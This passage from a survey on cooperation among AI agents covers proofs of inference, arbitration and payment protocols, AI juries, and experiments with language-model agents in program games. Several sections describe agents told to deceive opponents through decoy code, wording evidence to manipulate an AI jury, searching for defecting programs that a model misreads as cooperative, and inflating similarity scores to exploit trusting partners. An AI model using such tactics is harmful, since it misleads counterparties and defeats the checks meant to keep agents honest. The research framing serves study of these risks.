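| **Llama 2, 7 billion parameters** | zkLLM | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| **Llama 2, 7 billion parameters** | A general-purpose compiler from 2025 | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| **Llama 2, 13 billion parameters** | zkLLM | 986 seconds to commit and 803 to prove, per pass | *DiFR* |

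A model needs one pass to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. At the rates in the last row, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these models are small by 2026 standards. Checking a proof is much faster than making one. With the smaller Llama model, a zkLLM proof takes 2.36 seconds to check.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method that requires less computation. The provider records a fingerprint of the whole computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for the smaller Llama model. It can later reveal the values along one path through the network, and the other party can check them in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and reveals the weights along that path. A single check could miss a change elsewhere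 in the network.

Deposits can make occasional checks sufficient. If other agents check one run in a hundred and every check exposes any cheating, a deposit of more than 100 times what a player would gain by cheating deters it. But the player must not know in advance which runs the others will check. Wang suggests that an auditor with limited time could similarly check only some layers within a single run, choosing those that most affect the output. The auditor must then hide the selection from the provider or accept that some cheating may go undetected, and full protection still requires checking every layer.

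### Arbitration, payment mandates and AI juries

Courts and arbitrators can examine facts that are not on any ledger, and they can impose penalties larger than a deposit. But an AI agent is not a legal entity, so Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for its actions. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already allows electronic agents to form contracts with each other even if no human reviewed the terms.

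The association published this announcement on June 24, 2026. It runs the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger. The protocol records which terms applied to a transaction. Before paying, an agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a fingerprint from the seller. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and both sides keep a copy of the terms, so either can show that its copy matches if they later disagree about the wording. The association states that the protocol only proves what the agreement was and "does not make an agreement enforceable".

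*The Solution*, an early draft of the Agent Legal Context standard, has sellers publish a small file at a fixed web address. Software can read where the terms are and which law and dispute procedure apply, but it can't necessarily read the terms themselves, because sellers choose their format. A seller's terms could promise to match a competitor's price, for example, but the buyer's agent would have to interpret the wording. The announcement describes no method for working out what happens when two parties' terms depend on each other.

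The parties choose who decides a dispute. One option is arbitration by the association, whose awards are enforceable in more than 170 countries under the New York Convention, according to the Legal Context Protocol's website. Enforceable awards make a breach costly for a company with assets, though perhaps not when the purchase is worth a few cents.

The announcement also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2028 AI agents will handle 90% of purchases between businesses, worth more than $15 trillion. The association sells arbitration and would benefit from such growth, so the forecast is better read as part of its case for the protocol than as evidence of demand.

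Payment mandates address the narrower question of whether an agent may spend its user's money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. For example, a user might let an agent buy a camera for up to $500 this week. The user signs these limits on a screen that no language model controls, because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. If a merchant signs an offer at $480, the agent signs mandates that contain a fingerprint of the offer. Software that doesn't use a language model then checks the mandates against the user's limits, and would reject an offer at $520.

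These constraints are fully machine-readable. According to the payments company Eco, they cover budgets, price ranges, permitted payees and payment methods, dates, and limits on repeat purchases. The user's permission depends on the merchant's signed offer, so one party's statement is conditional on another's, but the permission does not oblige the agent to buy. Developers can add new types of constraint if they supply an algorithm for checking them. In principle, a new constraint could require another buyer to have signed a matching mandate, which would bring mandates closer to the conditional commitments in this literature.

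The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve it. According to its website, the Legal Context Protocol covers merchants' terms, mutual agreement and disputes, which payment authorisations leave out.

Internet Court aims to combine payment, escrow and dispute resolution. A group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched it as an open standard on July 10, 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). *Internet Court aims to become the legal infrastructure for agentic commerce* (Cartagena, 2026) reports that the agreements are written in ordinary language. Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) describes a version that ran on a test network in March. Each agreement contains a statement, guidelines for judging it and a definition of what counts as evidence.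 If both parties agree on the outcome, the case closes at once. Otherwise they submit evidence, and a jury of AI models rules for one party or declares the matter undetermined.

An agreement of this kind can make one party's payment depend on almost anything the other does, including whether it made a "reasonable effort". The software has to interpret the condition only if there is a dispute. But the parties then depend on the jury's interpretation, and a party might word its evidence to manipulate the models. In the donation game, the jury would be an oracle with an unknown error rate, so the players could not calculate how large a deposit they need.

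Better evidence does not remove the need for judgement. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a procedure for disputes between agents. It starts from the premise that a valid cryptographic proof does not establish that a party has fulfilled its contract. For example, a signed record can prove that an agent delivered a report on time even if the report is useless. The proposal is an individual submission from one company, not an adopted internet standard.

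### Reversing a commitment

Even a smart contract can sometimes be reversed. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took currency worth about $60 million. The code ran as written, but its developers had not intended it to allow this. Landis and Schwartzbach describe how Ethereum then changed its software to repair the damage, which split the blockchain into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. Commitments on a blockchain are therefore final only as long as enough of its users want to keep them, although users are unlikely to change the software over an ordinary agreement between two agents.

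Users will sometimes have good reason to want a commitment reversed. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an agent misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user doesn't support. But if users could cancel at will, nobody could rely on their agents' commitments. One way to reconcile these aims is to agree in advance on the grounds for reversal. In another example from Chan and colleagues, two users let their agents make a transaction on condition that it will be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its own rules. Neither user can then withdraw just because they change their mind, but both must accept the risk that the monitor will cancel an honest deal or let a dishonest one stand.

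## Experiments with language-model agents

The programs described so far judge each other by comparing texts, searching for proofs or running simulations. A language model can instead read another agent's code, or a plain description of its strategy, and predict what that agent will do. Ordinary programs are bad at this. In an open tournament in 2013, every program received its opponent's source code, but *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

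### Predicting cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 make random choices. Each model had to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

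A name like "Tit For Tat" reveals a program's strategy, so the researchers also prepared two disguised versions of the code. In the first, they removed the comments and replaced the strategy names. In the second, they also replaced all function and variable names with meaningless strings. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names replaced |
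|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models scored almost as well without the names, so they must have followed the logic of the code. Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss when it had to answer at once, and nearly doubled its score on the original code when it could reason first. All the models did worse on programs with random choices. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because the same random program can cooperate throughout one run and defect in the next.

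An accuracy of 88% would be enough to support cooperation in the donation game if the errors were spread evenly. Suppose Row cooperates whenever its model predicts that Column's program will, and the model is right about any program with probability *α*. A cooperative program then earns 3*α* − 1 on average, and a program that defects earns 3(1 − *α*). The cooperative program earns more if *α* is above 2/3, and at 88% it earns 1.64 while the defector earns 0.36.

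But Column doesn't have to submit a typical program. If it has access to the same model, it can try programs that defect until it finds one that the model classifies as cooperative, and then get a payoff of 3. The test is also easier than Row's task. It covers how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, but Row needs to know how Column's program treats Row's own program, which may depend on how Column's program interprets Row's.

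For short programs, an AI agent can sometimes supply a proof instead of a prediction, as in the Lean work by Duclaux and colleagues. Nobody then has to trust the model's reading of the code.

### Rewriting programs over ten stages

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for each other to read. Two agents, both running on Kimi K2, each submitted a program that played ten rounds of a game and received the text of the opposing program while it ran. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs for the next stage. Each match had ten stages, and each pairing of agents played ten matches.

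The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player moved around a small grid and picked up red and blue coins. A player gained 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it was the other player's colour, the other player lost 2. Cooperating meant leaving the other player's coins alone.

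All agents were to maximise their scores, but their instructions differed in what else they asked for:

- Selfish agents received no further aim.
- Cooperative agents were to score well in the most cooperative way available, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and to defend themselves if necessary.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent where this helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

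All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The other two types took moderate advantage of them. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while no type was clearly ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game.

A second model, GPT-4o, classified the purpose of each new program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they regularly used feints.

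Deceptive agents did not always carry out the deceptions they planned. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to work out how its opponent's program would reply to each possible move, and to use a decoy function to disguise this as a simpler rule. The finished program contains no decoy, and anyone who reads it can see the loop that predicts the opponent's replies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how the opponent's text flowed through each program and affected its decisions. The programs used this text most in the first stage, and their use of it then fell sharply. The agents still responded to their opponents, but they now did so by rewriting their own programs between stages. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, because the agents found that variants of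 tit for tat were nearly optimal.

Such programs respond to the opponent's moves over ten rounds, as in any repeated game, so they could have cooperated even if their code had been secret. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a single encounter, where an agent can base its decision only on the other's program.

To see which instructions would spread, the researchers used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation may have survived there because tit for tat is easy to write. The Coin Game requires planning in space and time, which is harder to put into a program.

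A smaller experiment tested whether language models could get around the fragility of exact matching. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were meant to detect similar code, using tools such as keyword searches, and cooperate with it. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two separately written exact-match programs would cooperate far less. However, the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that followed only that advice would also have cooperated, regardless of their code.

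### Writing a reply to a known program

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a technical report from December 2025, uses language models to improve programs step by step. One agent's program stays fixed while the model o4-mini reads it and writes the best reply it can find. The new program runs against the fixed one, and the model receives any error messages and a record of the game. It revises the program several times, and then the agents swap roles. The method returns the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

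The researchers tested this on three games in which both players always get the same payoff and must coordinate on the best combination of actions. In the hardest game, the best combination gives each player 11, but if only one of them aims for it, both can lose 30. The agents reached the best outcome almost immediately in all three games. In a fourth task, two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average score fluctuated and got worse in the later steps.

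These games all lack the incentive to defect that conditional commitments are meant to overcome. The method might well fail in the donation game. The language model reads the other program while writing its own, but the finished program doesn't read anything, so it can't reward or punish a change in the other's code. The best reply to such a program is to defect, so two agents that took turns writing best replies would end up at mutual defection.

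### Commitments in ordinary language

In Glass's tournament, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code, and a language model reads both documents and decides what the first strategy would do to the second. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either keeps everything or splits them equally with a recipient who has no say. Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43. Every strategy plays both roles against every other and against itself. The incentives resemble those of the donation game, with a benefit about five times the cost.

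Claude Opus 4.6 judged a tournament of nine strategies. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, came first. The strategy that always takes came last because only the one that always shares gave it anything. The strategy that always shares came eighth, since four of the nine strategies took from it.

When Mirror meets its own copy, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule. The theory of conditional commitments had to remove this ambiguity with exact definitions, whereas the language model chose sharing without them. Paraphrasing a document would presumably not have changed much, while an exact-match program fails to recognize a copy with one extra space. But a single model interpreted all the documents in this tournament. Two agents with their own interpreters might resolve the same ambiguity differently, and then one would share while the other took.

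Conditional cooperators can also conflict over how to treat third parties. A strategy called Cooperation coalition does not share with anyone who is generous to exploiters, including unconditional sharers. Another, Chivalry, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer. Each therefore took from the other, although both are meant to protect cooperation.

### Contracts and mediators chosen by vote

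Researchers tried contracts on simpler learning agents before they tried them on language models. In a 2024 paper, Haupt, Christoffersen, Hadfield-Menell and a colleague studied formal contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning. Tewolde and colleagues note that some versions of such contracts can exclude equilibria with a low total payoff, but may divide the gains very unequally. By 2023, a group that included Christoffersen and Hadfield-Menell had also tried contracts with language-model agents.

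CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, is the broadest comparison so far of ways to make language models cooperate. It covers four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

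For contracts, the experiment had four steps:

1. Each agent proposes a contract that assigns a payment to every action. For example, a defector might have to pay the other player 2 points.
2. All agents see the proposals and vote for as many as they like. The one with the most votes wins, and chance decides ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract. It takes effect only if everybody signs.
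4. The agents play the game, and the software adds the payments to their scores.

Mediators were proposed and voted on in the same way. A proposal lists what the mediator will do for each number of players who delegate to it, such as "defect if one delegates, cooperate if two do". This is a machine-readable version of "I cooperate if you do", and two agents that delegate to such a mediator are in much the same position as two that submit the same program.

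Unlike publishing a condition, these arrangements require a vote. An agent that publishes DUPOC needs nobody's approval and doesn't have to know what the others will publish. In CoopEval, the agents settle on one text before they play, so they can't end up with incompatible commitments. Tewolde and colleagues considered presenting all the proposals at once, but expected this to give the agents a severe coordination problem. A contract also differs from a published condition in that it works through payments instead of conditional actions. Its only conditional part is the signature, which binds an agent only if the others sign too.

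In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
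| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public-goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two scored almost the same, and in the trust game repetition did better than both. Under reputation, agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. When they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, the average fell to 0.227, although in theory the extra information should help.

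The models were fairly good at designing their own institutions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models usually voted for it and signed it. Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

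A contract can also be bad for the agent that signs it. Under contracts in the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everybody had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got from full cooperation. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes too generous. The problem mostly disappeared in the simulated populations as GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected, became rarer.

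Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated successfully, and the averages rose to almost 1. The models didn't learn during these simulations and only the mix of models changed, so the high averages don't show that GPT-4o or Qwen would learn to use a mediator well.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde warns against reading the table as a ranking of whole families of mechanisms, because the experiment tested only one or two versions of each. Contracts and mediation may have succeeded because of the vote, whereas the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a reputation. The researchers also ran each combination of models only three times, so only the aggregate results are reliable. The software carried out every contract exactly, at no cost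 and with perfect knowledge of who had defected. Contracts could lose their advantage over repetition, which needs no enforcement, if the oracle made mistakes or a partner could avoid paying.

### A similarity score that means nothing

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate with agents that resemble them. Each of nine models was told how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and then played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. At first the researchers made up the similarity scores.

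Six of the models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of cases, and its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Three models cooperated at least sometimes when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable.

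The models' written reasoning shows that they were mostly pursuing their own interest. Many treated the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. In the donation game, cooperating is then worth 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so such a model cooperates when *b* is above 1/3. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth 3(1 − *b*), so these models cooperate only when *b* is above 2/3.

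Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. This gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, while at *b* = 1 the players must choose whatever is best for both when they act alike. Mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium in the donation game when *b* is above 1/3, but in the program game mutual defection is always an equilibrium.

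Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists count a player's choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theorists reply that one player's choice doesn't affect the other's, so defecting still gains 1. The theory of similarity-based cooperation described earlier avoids the dispute because the players submit their policies before the score is computed, and a less cooperative policy changes the score. In this experiment, the model receives the score before choosing. Defecting changes neither the score nor the other player's action, so the score is not a commitment by anyone.

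The researchers then replaced the invented scores with real ones, which they calculated by comparing the models' answers on existing tests of subjects such as moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge and personality. It made little difference which test they used, or whether they used one at all. Gemini and Claude models even responded to scores that were random noise. When models judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated it as high, and so cooperated more reliably.

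This makes similarity scores easy to abuse. An owner who could influence the reported score could raise it, tell their agent to defect, and collect a payoff of 3 from each partner that trusted the score.

### Whether newer models would behave differently

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and the evidence about how stronger ones would behave is mixed. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o, the oldest model in CoopEval, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost never did. Better models therefore don't seem to make commitments unnecessary. But the newer models handled mediators and contracts more competently than GPT-4o, so published conditions may become more useful as models improve. Stronger models may also become more willing to cooperate with similar agents. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus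 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory.

Glass had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge his strategies a second time, but neither played. As players, they could also write documents or programs meant to mislead other models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models read strategies from a research library, whose authors had no reason to hide what the strategies do. A test of published commitments between strong models would need one model to write programs meant to deceive another, and to gain if the deception worked.
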